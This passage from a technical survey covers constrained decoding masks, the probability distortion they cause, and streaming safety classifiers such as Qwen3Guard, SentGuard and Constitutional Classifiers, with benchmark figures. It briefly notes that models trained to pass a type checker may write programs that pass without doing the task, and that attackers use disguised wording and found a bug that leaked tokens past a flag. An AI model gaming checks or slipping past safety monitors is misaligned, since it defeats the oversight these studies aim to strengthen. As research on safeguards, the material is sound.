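Users want true coverage, but no finite set of samples can establish it because a schema can allow infinitely many documents. Geng and colleagues call the ratio of empirical to declared coverage the compliance rate. On a collection of large schemas from GitHub, XGrammar accepted 69% and produced valid output for 28%, a compliance rate of 41%. Guidance, whose makers also built LLGuidance, accepted 60% and produced valid output for 41%. OpenAI's service accepted 9% and produced valid output for all the schemas it accepted.

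A high compliance rate says nothing about wrong rejections. An engine that allowed only one valid document for each schema would score 100%. Geng and colleagues therefore also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which has valid and invalid documents for 45 categories of schema feature. They call an engine "over-constrained" if it rejects a valid document and "under-constrained" if it allows an invalid one. This table shows the number of categories in which each failure happened at least once:

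| Failure | Outlines | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engine couldn't process a schema | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Wrong rejection | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Missed violation | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

XGrammar accepted nearly every schema but missed violations in 38 categories. The other three engines refused schemas more often. This partly explains their low counts of wrong rejections and missed violations, because an engine cannot make either error on a schema it has refused.

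Those tests used the engines as they stood in early 2025, and Picard, in *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, tested later versions by examining whole masks. A replay checks only whether an engine accepts the next token in the sample, while a mask shows which tokens in the entire vocabulary it accepts. Picard compared the masks of three engines at 431,966 positions in documents for 5,047 schemas. Whenever one engine accepted a token that another rejected, the program had an engine that accepted it continue to the end of a document, then ran a validator on the result.

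Suppose the schema requires a date and the text so far is `"2026`. One engine allows a slash next, and another rejects it. The first engine goes on to produce `"2026/05/26"`. The date format requires hyphens, so the first engine missed a violation. If the finished document had been valid, the second engine would have been wrong to reject the slash.

| Engine | Schemas refused | Tokens wrongly rejected | Tokens wrongly accepted |
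|---|---|---|---|
| dotjson | 403 | 0 | 0 |
| LLGuidance | 424 | 1,470,773 | 429 |
| XGrammar | 38 | 90,877 | 3,417,108 |

Picard works for .txt, the company that makes dotjson. The counts leave out disagreements that the company classified as deliberate departures from the standard, including about 3.4 million for dotjson. The method also can't detect a mistake that all three engines share. The totals look less alarming when averaged over all positions. LLGuidance wrongly rejected three to four tokens per position, out of a vocabulary of about 151,000.

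A wrong rejection matters much more if the model was likely to choose the rejected token. Picard also measured Qwen3-14B's accuracy on a tool-calling test. The model scored 78.2% without constraints, 75.3% with LLGuidance, 75.8% with XGrammar and 80.2% with dotjson. Picard attributes the two lower scores to wrong rejections, but LLGuidance made 16 times as many as XGrammar and scored almost the same.

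For 9,558 schemas, *Good-Enough Structured Generation* let the model write freely, validated the finished document and gave the model any errors as feedback. This method reached 95% coverage, while some popular masking engines reached as little as 50%. The method typically took one to three seconds longer per schema.

### What wrong rejections do to working code

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* measured how wrong rejections affect the programs that models write. It used Mündler and colleagues' TypeScript checker, which allows a prefix only if it can find a well-typed completion. Six open models wrote programs for 159 HumanEval tasks, and the weakest and strongest of the six also did 390 MBPP tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times at each of three sampling temperatures, both with and without the checker, for a total of about 104,000 programs. A program counted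 as a failure if it wasn't finished within 1,000 tokens and 300 seconds.

These are the results at the lowest temperature, 0.1, in percent:

| Model and benchmark | Passes its tests, no checker | Passes its tests, with checker | Compiles, no checker | Compiles, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 35.7 | 32.0 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 50.4 | 44.9 | 87.1 | 86.0 |
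| Gemma 2 9B, HumanEval | 58.4 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, HumanEval | 70.4 | 67.6 | 98.3 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 82.3 | 72.3 | 98.1 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 79.5 | 70.1 | 96.4 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B, HumanEval | 74.8 | 68.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 |
| CodeLlama 34B, HumanEval | 50.3 | 46.5 | 92.6 | 94.9 |

Across all three temperatures, the models wrote significantly more working programs without the checker in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the other two showed no statistically significant difference. The checker is meant to prevent compile errors, but at this temperature it usually lowered the share of programs that compiled, largely because some programs were never finished. Qwen2.5 32B ran out of tokens or time on 3.5% of its HumanEval programs with the checker and on none without it.

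To find the cause, the researchers did the first part of the replay test. They ran the checker on 4,231 compilable programs that Gemma 2 2B had written for HumanEval without constraints. The checker rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

One rejected program counts even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards). It calls a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it, which the checker doesn't support. With the checker on, the model had written `is` when the mask ruled out the rest of the name, so it wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. It then defined a helper function, `isN`, that the program never used. The resulting program had correct types but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the same workaround led the model into a loop that lasted until it reached a limit.

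Many wrong rejections did less damage than this. The checker would have blocked almost a quarter of Gemma 2 2B's compiling programs, but the share that passed their tests fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points on HumanEval. The model must often have found another way to write a working program. The replay test therefore shows how often a checker wrongly interferes, but measuring the resulting harm requires comparing results with the checker on and off.

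### Why the earlier study found gains

Mündler and colleagues tested the same six models with the same checker and reported gains. With type constraints, Qwen2.5 32B's score rose from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval and from 76.3% to 76.6% on MBPP.

The difference in set-up probably explains most of the disagreement. Mündler and colleagues used the checker only on programs that had failed to compile without it. Qwen2.5 32B wrote 1,020 programs for the two benchmarks, and 36 failed to compile. With the checker on, 21 of those 36 compiled and 15 passed their tests. The later study also used the checker on programs that had no compile error to prevent, which were the large majority, so it could wrongly reject code in those too.

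Both results can therefore be right. This checker helps when it is used for a second attempt after a program has failed to compile, but does harm when it runs on every program.

The six models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones make fewer type errors, so a checker has fewer to correct, but a wrong rejection still blocks code that would have worked. Neither study tested a recent frontier model.

### Retraining the model or widening the grammar

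*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* also tried training models to avoid code that the checker rejects. The researchers chose tasks on which fewer than 10% of a model's programs passed the checker, and rewarded the model whenever a new program passed, whether or not it worked. After training, the share of programs generated without constraints that the checker would accept rose from 72% to 92% on HumanEval.

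Qwen2.5 32B's HumanEval score with the checker on rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, but its score without the checker was still higher, at 82.0%. Gemma 2 2B's gap on HumanEval nearly closed, but only because its score without the checker fell from 35.7% to 32.8%, while its score with the checker stayed at about 32%. Training with this reward may have led the model to write programs that pass the checker but don't do the task. The final test also included the tasks used for training.

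The same paper then tested what happens when a checker makes no wrong rejections. It used TOML, a format for configuration files whose syntax is simple enough for a grammar to cover fully. Three models wrote documents for 100 tasks, ten times each. The researchers compared no checker, a full grammar, and four grammars that each forbade something TOML allows. None of these restrictions prevented a model from expressing the right data. The table shows the percentage of documents that matched the reference solution exactly:

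| Grammar | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Full TOML | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No dotted keys, such as `a.b = 1` | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before `=` | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The full grammar helped the weakest model a great deal and never made results worse. Forbidding comments or dotted keys made almost no difference, probably because these tasks seldom required them. But models nearly always put a space before an equals sign, and when the grammar forbade that space, the 80-billion-parameter model, the newest and largest of the three, ran out of tokens or time on 97% of its documents. The harm from a wrong rejection depends on how likely the model is to write what the checker blocks, and a more capable model isn't necessarily better at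 working around the block.

The full grammar couldn't detect duplicate keys, so it also missed some violations, but it still helped. The paper nevertheless recommends that designers who can't avoid both errors eliminate missed violations first, so that every finished program is certain to satisfy the checker's rules. In *Language Models Need Some Space*, Cesario (2026) also wants to exclude all invalid programs, and proposes reducing the resulting harm by changing the training data, the programming language or the model's architecture.

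That advice makes sense if the early check is the only one. If a compiler or validator also checks the finished output, it is better to eliminate wrong rejections first, since the final check can catch missed violations but cannot undo wrong rejections.

### A perfect mask still changes the probabilities

A checker can pass every replay test and still make some valid outputs far too likely. Suppose a paint shop sells dark red, light red and light blue, and a model must name one in two tokens. It writes `dark` with probability 0.6 and `light` with probability 0.4. After `dark`, it writes `blue` with probability 0.9 and `red` with probability 0.1. After `light`, `blue` and `red` are equally likely.

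The shop doesn't sell dark blue. A perfect mask allows `dark`, because `dark red` is valid, and then blocks `blue`. Every output that starts with `dark` therefore becomes `dark red`.

| Output | Model alone | Invalid outputs discarded | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| dark red | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| dark blue | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| light red | 0.20 | 0.435 | 0.20 |
| light blue | 0.20 | 0.435 | 0.20 |

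The third column shows the result of letting the model write freely and discarding every `dark blue`, which preserves the relative probabilities of the remaining outputs. With the mask, the output that was originally least likely becomes the most likely. Most of the probability of `dark` came from `dark blue`, but the mask blocks `blue` only after `dark` has been chosen.

To get the third column while writing from left to right, a decoder has to look ahead. Let *h*(*w*) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from the prefix *w*, finishes with a valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the correct probability of the next token *v* is

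*p*(*v* | *w*) × *h*(*wv*) / *h*(*w*).

In the example, *h* is 0.1 after `dark`, 1 after `light` and 0.46 at the start. The correct probability of `dark` is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46, or about 0.13. A mask tests only whether a valid continuation exists, so it treats a 10% chance of a valid ending the same as certainty.

The distortion can build up over many tokens. *AdapTrack* (2025) derives how masking changes the ratio between the probabilities of two valid outputs. In effect, masking divides each output's probability by the share of probability that the mask allowed at each step. For `dark red`, the mask allowed everything at the first step and 0.1 at the second, so its probability rises from 0.06 to 0.6.

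*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the total change from the model's own behaviour becomes large when the model gives allowed tokens only a small share of the probability at many steps. Logging that share during generation takes little compute and can help find problems, though a low value isn't always a problem. If the model would most likely begin with "Here is the JSON" but the mask allows only an opening bracket, the mask raises the probability of every valid output by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. A low share in the middle of the output is more worrying. It may mean that the mask has led the model into a prefix it would otherwise have finished differently, or that the checker is wrongly rejecting the model's most likely continuations.

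Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how this could produce a wrong answer. A model would otherwise write `89,000`, but the format doesn't allow commas, so after `89` it might continue to `890000`. Li and colleagues, who designed sLua, also link the distortion to the endless repetition that constrained models sometimes produce, and note that penalising repeated tokens doesn't remove the cause.

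Masking doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. Geng and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on three reasoning tasks. With Guidance, its score rose from 80.1% to 83.8% on school mathematics problems and by about 3 points on the other two. The format let the model reason in free text before it gave a short answer, so the mask blocked little while the model worked out the solution.

### Restoring the right probabilities

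Computing *h* exactly is rarely practical because it requires summing over all possible continuations. In 2024 Park, Wang and colleagues named this quantity "expected future grammaticality" and called the attempt to follow the correct probabilities "grammar-aligned decoding". Their method, ASAp, starts like an ordinary mask. Each time it finds a dead end, it lowers its estimate of *h* for the prefixes that led there, so that later samples avoid them. Its probabilities approach the correct ones as the number of samples grows, but the first outputs can be as distorted as those from an ordinary mask.

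*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead revises valid outputs step by step, getting closer to the right distribution with each revision. The researchers tested the method on fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many varied inputs. A distorted distribution can make those inputs less varied. The method's inputs ran more of the program's code than inputs from ASAp or ordinary masking did.

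Both methods are only approximately right after a finite number of steps. The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which generates outputs without constraints and discards the invalid ones. It discards 54% of outputs in the paint example and can discard more than 99% for strict formats.

Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, reduce this waste without losing exactness. Their method, CARS, also starts with free samples. At each step of a sample, it uses a checker to find every forbidden token that the model could have written there. It records the resulting dead prefixes and subtracts their probability from future samples. If the first sample is `dark blue`, CARS removes that output's probability of 0.54 and lowers the probability of `dark` to 0.13. From then on, every sample in this example is valid and has the correct probability.

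Real formats have many more dead prefixes. In one fuzzing test, CARS still rejected 70% to 95% of its samples after the first 100. A simpler method that recorded only the failures it had seen was still rejecting over 99% after 1,000. CARS therefore suits tasks that need many outputs from the same prompt, because later samples can reuse the records. CARS is exact only if the checker makes no wrong rejections, since it permanently removes every prefix it records as dead. Missed violations in the early check don't affect exactness as long as CARS tests each finished sample.

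In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate *h* in advance instead. For each grammar, they let the model write 1,000 outputs without constraints and replay them through the parser. They then train a small statistical model that uses the parser's state, the lexer's state and the next token to predict whether the finished output will be valid. During generation, their system, SHIM, multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this prediction.

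They tested it with a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 small grammars for logical formulas. The simpler of their two full versions matched the correct distribution at least as well as a plain mask on 12 of the 14. It took 2.5 seconds per output on average, compared with 3.0 for the mask and 16.6 for ASAp. It was faster than the mask probably because it avoided prefixes that force a long ending.

The same version did better than the mask on three of four database queries and worse on the fourth, the only one that combined several tables. ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single output with the full SQL grammar, while SHIM took a few seconds. But SHIM changes only the probabilities of tokens that the mask allows, so it can't restore an output that the checker wrongly rejects.

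## Judging harm and quality from partial text

A grammar or type checker can't determine whether a response is harmful or helpful, so developers train classifiers to do this. A classifier is a model that reads a text and returns a score, such as the probability that the text is harmful. Many classifiers are built for complete responses, but when a product streams its output, the classifier has to score the response before the model finishes writing it.

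### How the policy is worded

Suppose a user asks how to recognise a scam email, and the model starts with an example: "Your account is locked. Reply with your password." If the policy forbids scam messages anywhere in a response, this partial output already violates it, and nothing the model adds can change that. If the policy instead forbids responses that help people commit fraud, any verdict at this point is a prediction, because the model may go on to explain either the warning signs or how to make the message more convincing.

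A response that starts harmlessly can also become harmful later. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a response that begins by calling poaching illegal and damaging, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide.

Helpfulness is just as hard to judge early. A model may correct a wrong calculation two lines later, or end a good explanation with the wrong answer. Systems that use reward models (classifiers that score quality) to drop weak candidates early therefore also rely on predictions of how good the finished output will be.

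A forbidden word at the end of a prefix may be unfinished, like the identifiers in the incident report. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) gives the example of "cat", which may become "cats". The checker also has to hold back the piece of text that completes a forbidden phrase, because once the user has received that piece, even a correct verdict comes too late to block the phrase.

Stopping a response early can change the policy a product enforces. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes the usual rule for testing streaming classifiers, which counts a response as unsafe if the classifier raises an alarm at any point. If a product stops at the first alarm, the model never writes the explanation that would have made the scam example acceptable, so a developer who intends to judge whole responses may end up forbidding certain passages. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how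 a classifier may stop a response at the word "overdose" even though the response is about preventing overdoses.

### Labelling unfinished text

To train a classifier on prefixes, developers need a label for each prefix, but most datasets have only one label per response. Copying that label to every prefix would mark an opening "The" as harmful whenever the response later turns harmful. The two main alternatives are to label whether the text so far is already unsafe (boundary detection) and to estimate how harmful the finished response is likely to be (forecasting).

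The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses boundary detection for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a classifier that scores every token as the model writes it. To find the boundary in an unsafe response, the developers did the following:

1. They cut the response after each token and had several language models continue each prefix.
2. A classifier for complete responses, Qwen3Guard-Gen, judged the results. A prefix went on to the next step if at least 85% of its continuations made the response unsafe or controversial.
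3. A large language model judged the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what would come next.
4. The first prefix that failed both tests marked the boundary. The developers labelled the tokens before it safe and gave the rest the label of the whole response.

The third step is necessary because language models sometimes continue harmless text with harmful text. Without this step, the boundary could fall before anything harmful appeared.

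Li and colleagues trained their Streaming Content Monitor on labels for individual words. A language model labelled each sentence in about 29,000 responses, and the researchers then marked words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful. The monitor scores each new token and stops the response once it has counted *k* harmful ones. In training, it also classifies the complete response and is penalized if it finds no harmful token in a harmful response. The method assumes harmless responses contain no harmful tokens, so the monitor should score a scam email as harmless when the response quotes it as a warning, even though it may have to do so before the model has written the warning.

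Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, use forecasting for their classifier, StreamGuard. Let *x* be the user's prompt, *w* the prefix and *u* a possible continuation. A judge *J* gives each complete response a harm score between 0 and 1. The value that StreamGuard learns to predict is the average score over likely continuations:

*V*(*x*, *w*) = E[ *J*(*x*, *wu*) ], with *u* drawn from *q*(· | *x*, *w*).

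Here *q* is the distribution of continuations. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the researchers estimated it from samples. Four language models each wrote four continuations of a prefix, Qwen3Guard scored the 16 results, and the mean became the training target:

*V* ≈ (1/16) × [ *J*(*x*, *wu*₁) + … + *J*(*x*, *wu*₁₆) ].

If the judge scores 12 of 16 continuations as 1 and the rest as 0, the target is 0.75. This target is closely related to *h*, the probability of a valid ending, which an ordinary mask ignores. If the judge gave only scores of 0 and 1, and the continuations came from the monitored model itself, *V* would equal 1 − *h*.

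Kavumba and colleagues illustrate the difference between boundary detection and forecasting with the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must". A boundary detector may label it safe because it contains no instructions yet, while a forecaster should give it a high risk score if most continuations would give instructions.

The AI company Anthropic has used versions of both ideas in its Constitutional Classifiers, which block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) trained the first version's output classifier to predict the label of the whole response from every prefix. This amounts to forecasting, with each prefix labelled according to its one continuation in the dataset. If half of the training responses with a certain opening are harmful, the best score for that opening is 0.5.

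*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained to keep its score low during the harmless opening of a harmful response and raise it only when harm appears. Training weights each position in a response in proportion to exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*), where *z*ₜ is the classifier's score at token *t* and *τ* is a constant. Positions with low scores count for very little, so the classifier is barely penalized for rating the opening of a harmful response as harmless. A high score anywhere in a harmless response gets a large weight and a large penalty. The classifier can thus learn roughly where harm begins without anyone labelling the boundary.

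### Accuracy without the ending

Researchers usually report the accuracy of these classifiers as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it is high only if both are high.

According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the streaming version scores about two points lower on average than the version that reads complete responses. Kavumba and colleagues compared Qwen3Guard with StreamGuard. The first column of figures in this table is the average F1 over six benchmarks, and the others are percentages:

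| Classifier | F1 | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (complete responses) | 83.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 78.8 | 88.3 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | 81.0 | 91.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 80.4 | 89.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| StreamGuard 1B | 80.2 | 92.9 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| StreamGuard 3B | 81.0 | 92.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
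| StreamGuard 8B | 81.9 | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

The timing figures come from 813 unsafe responses in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. An alarm was on time if it came by the end of that sentence and late if it came afterwards.

This is an easy test of timing because the marked sentence came first in 91% of the responses. A classifier that flagged every response at its first token would be on time in all of them. The last column partly guards against this by showing how often each classifier flagged harmless responses from the XSTest benchmark, which share much of their wording with unsafe requests. But neither test measures how well a classifier catches a response that turns harmful after several harmless paragraphs.

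The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also tested responses that included the model's reasoning before its answer. On answers alone, the classifier raised its first alarm inside the marked sentence in about 86% of cases. With reasoning included, it detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only about 67% of cases.

A forecaster's behaviour also depends on how its developers combine the scores of the sampled continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues replaced the mean of the 16 scores with the highest one, on-time alarms rose from 92.6% to 95.1%, but the share of harmless responses flagged rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. With the lowest score, on-time alarms fell to 82.5%. Results also varied with the models that wrote the continuations. Alarms were on time in 93.8% of cases with only an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and in 85.9% with only a Qwen model of similar size. A developer whose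 model behaves differently from those used in training may need new forecasts.

### Running a whole-response classifier on prefixes

A developer who already has a classifier for complete responses could rerun it as the text grows. Li and colleagues tested this with classifiers they had trained on complete responses. The best-known drawback is the extra computation needed to reread the text each time, but accuracy also suffered. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses fell from 92.75 on complete responses to 78.60 on growing prefixes. The model still caught 98% of harmful responses, but it wrongly stopped 37% of harmless ones. The Streaming Content Monitor of the same size scored 97.45 and wrongly stopped about 2% of harmless responses.

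Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, found even more false alarms on their own benchmark, StreamSafe, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its answers. In this table, the first column of figures is the F1 score on complete responses. The other two come from running the same classifiers after every sentence:

| Classifier | F1, complete responses | Unsafe responses caught within two sentences | Safe responses flagged at some point |
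|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 95.3 | 52.0% | 45.4% |
| WildGuard 7B | 95.4 | 61.5% | 45.2% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 91.8 | 74.8% | 59.4% |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 91.0 | 30.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.5, with a prompt | 95.8 | 31.1% | 7.4% |

Four specialised classifiers and GPT-5.5 all did well on complete responses. On partial text, however, the specialised classifiers each flagged between a quarter and more than half of the safe responses at least once. One likely reason is that a model often discusses a harmful request in its reasoning before declining it. GPT-5.5 raised few false alarms but was slow to recognise harm.

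The problem is much smaller on some other benchmarks. On WildGuardTest, Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 7.9% of safe responses when it checked after every sentence. Developers therefore can't infer how a classifier will behave on prefixes from its score on complete responses, so they need to test it on the kind of text their product streams.

### One check per sentence

Yu and colleagues trained a classifier, SentGuard, to judge text at the end of each sentence. For unsafe responses, the training data includes prefixes that end before the first unsafe sentence, labelled safe, and prefixes that end after it, labelled unsafe. Including these prefixes, rather than training only on complete responses, raised the share of unsafe WildGuardTest responses caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%.

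SentGuard checks one sentence while the language model writes the next:

1. The model writes a sentence into a hidden buffer.
2. SentGuard reads the user's question and the response up to the end of that sentence. Meanwhile, the model continues with the next sentence.
3. If the text passes, the product shows the sentence to the user. If it fails, the product stops the response or replaces the rest.

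SentGuard checks each sentence before the user sees it, so there is no exposure window, although it can still miss harm. The product also has to enforce the verdict correctly. When Sharma and colleagues invited people to attack an early version of their system, an implementation bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response.

A SentGuard check takes 36 milliseconds on average. The "sentences" it checks can also end at a comma, and they average about 10 tokens. At 160 tokens per second, the language model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write 10 tokens, so each check finishes before the next sentence does. Only the last check adds a delay, because the model has nothing left to write by then. If the model paused for every check, an average response of 16 sentences would take 576 milliseconds longer. Yu and colleagues calculated these delays by replaying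 finished responses, so the figures don't include the effects of a busy server.

On average over five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. Its false-alarm rate ranged from about 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. The two sentences are counted from the start of the response, wherever the harm begins, and total roughly 20 tokens. If a response turns harmful only in its fifth sentence, detection counts as early only if SentGuard flags the response before anything harmful appears. The 90.5% figure therefore measures how early SentGuard reacts more than how accurately it locates harm.

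### How small error rates add up

A false-alarm rate that looks negligible for one check can become a serious problem over a whole response. Suppose each check wrongly flags harmless text with probability *a*, independently of the others. The probability of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ:

| False-alarm rate per check | 1 check | 16 checks | 160 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
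| 1% | 1% | 15% | 80% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 15% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.16% | 1.6% | 9.5% |

A 160-token response needs 160 checks if a classifier runs on every token, but only about 16 if it runs on every SentGuard sentence. To keep false alarms below 1% of such responses, a token-level classifier could wrongly flag text in only about 0.006% of its checks.

The checks are not independent. Neighbouring prefixes share nearly all of their text, so a classifier that rates one correctly will usually rate the other correctly too. The probability of at least one false alarm in a response therefore lies somewhere between the rate for a single check and *n* times that rate. Measuring false alarms per response is more reliable than calculating them from the rate per check. A developer can run the classifier over a large sample of harmless responses, record the highest harm score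 in each, and set the threshold so that only one response in a thousand, for example, crosses it. This accounts for both the repeated checks and the overlap between prefixes, provided that the sample resembles real traffic in length and subject.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) similarly uses a single threshold for all steps, chosen to keep the monitor's error rates within set limits. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold.

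How many of a classifier's flags are correct also depends on the share of harmful responses in real traffic. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 responses is harmful and a classifier catches 90% of those while flagging 7.41% of the harmless ones. Out of a million responses, it would correctly stop 900 and wrongly stop about 74,000. Benchmarks often contain unusually difficult cases, so a classifier will probably flag a smaller share of harmless responses in ordinary traffic. But even if it flagged only 0.1% of them, about half of the responses it stopped would be harmless.

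### Requiring more than one alarm

A checker can reduce false alarms by ignoring isolated ones. Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response only when it judges two consecutive tokens unsafe or controversial. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, this rule would reduce the chance of a false alarm in a 160-token response from 80% to about 1.6%. The actual improvement is smaller because errors often occur in runs, since a word like "overdose" can affect the scores of several tokens.

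Requiring two alarms in a row also delays correct alarms. If the classifier has a 90% chance of flagging each token of a harmful passage, the first alarm comes after 1.1 tokens on average, and two in a row take 2.3. If the chance is only 50%, the averages are 2 tokens and 6. For a classifier that runs once per sentence, the same rule would delay every alarm by at least one sentence.

The Streaming Content Monitor counts the tokens it classifies as harmful, wherever they appear, and stops the response at the *k*th. When Li and colleagues raised *k* from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a low *k* for children's products and a higher one for customer service. But a total count is risky for long responses, because false positives accumulate. At an error rate of 1% per token, a harmless response of 1,000 tokens would contain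 10 false positives on average, enough to reach even the highest *k* they tested.

Averaging the scores avoids this problem, because an old error affects the average less as new scores come in. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifier on the mean score over 16 tokens, so that one unusually high score couldn't flag a response by itself. In use, the classifier keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number.

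A related method, the cumulative sum, adds evidence of harm, subtracts evidence of harmlessness, never lets the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) cites a classical result that this method detects a change with the shortest worst-case delay for a given average time between false alarms, if we know how the scores are distributed before and after the change. These distributions are rarely known for generated text, so the result doesn't guarantee the shortest delay there.

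### Judging the answer together with the question

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers used two separate classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. In tests on chemical weapons information, the model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary traffic it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

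A classifier that reads only the output can miss harm that depends on the conversation. "Yes, use twice as much" may be good advice about flour but dangerous advice about medicine. People trying to get around safeguards can also ask for an answer in disguised terms that make little sense without the question.

For the second version, Cunningham and colleagues therefore used an "exchange classifier", which reads the user's message and then judges the response in that context as the model writes it. When testers tried to defeat the safeguards, they found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as with separate classifiers. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read the output.

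### A cheap first check and a costlier second one

To reduce this computation, Cunningham and colleagues added a smaller classifier that reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces such staged designs to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for finding objects in pictures, which used a quick test to discard most of the regions that contained nothing of interest.

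The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. Together they therefore used 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, since each leads only to another check. Missed violations matter much more, because the second stage never receives those exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

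They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from numbers the language model has already computed while generating text. The probe adds almost no computation. If its score is high, a separate classifier also evaluates the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic reported a similar result on its Alignment Science blog, where a method that reused the model's computations and added only one layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier that required about 25% more computation.

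These are the measured results for the four designs, with the cost of the first set at 100:

| Design | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses found | Test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
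| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last design passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this design used about 1% of the computation needed to run the language model Claude Opus 4. The designs clearly differ by a large amount in the computation they need, but so few weaknesses were found that the last three could easily be equally hard to defeat. The third design also benefited from newer models and other improvements, so the staged structure explains only part of its reduction in computation.

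A second check can reduce false alarms as well as computation. Wang and colleagues' system FreoStream uses a small streaming classifier to read every token. When the classifier raises an alarm, a second check writes a short forecast of the rest of the response, reasons about the whole, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe", so the second check can cancel an alarm. StreamGuard instead uses forecasts to raise alarms sooner.

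Wang and colleagues tested FreoStream on four collections of sensitive but harmless requests. It wrongly blocked 28.7% of responses without the second check and 7.2% with it. The share of attacks that succeeded rose only slightly, from 12.0% to 12.5%. An ordinary classifier of the same size that read the complete response wrongly blocked 17.1%, so making up for the missing text can't explain all of the improvement. The second check's reasoning probably helped too. The language model keeps writing during this check, so the user may read more of a harmful response before the check stops it, unless the product holds the text back.

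## What early rejection saves and what it throws away

A system can stop an output early because it has proved that no continuation would be valid, or because it predicts that the finished output will be poor. An incident report that already contains a circular dependency can't become valid, so stopping the model loses no valid output. But if a reward model gives the first half of an essay a low score, the second half might still have been excellent. In both cases, the developer has to ask whether the saved tokens justify running the checks, but when the system relies on predictions, the developer also has to find out how many good outputs it discards.

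### The cost of a restart

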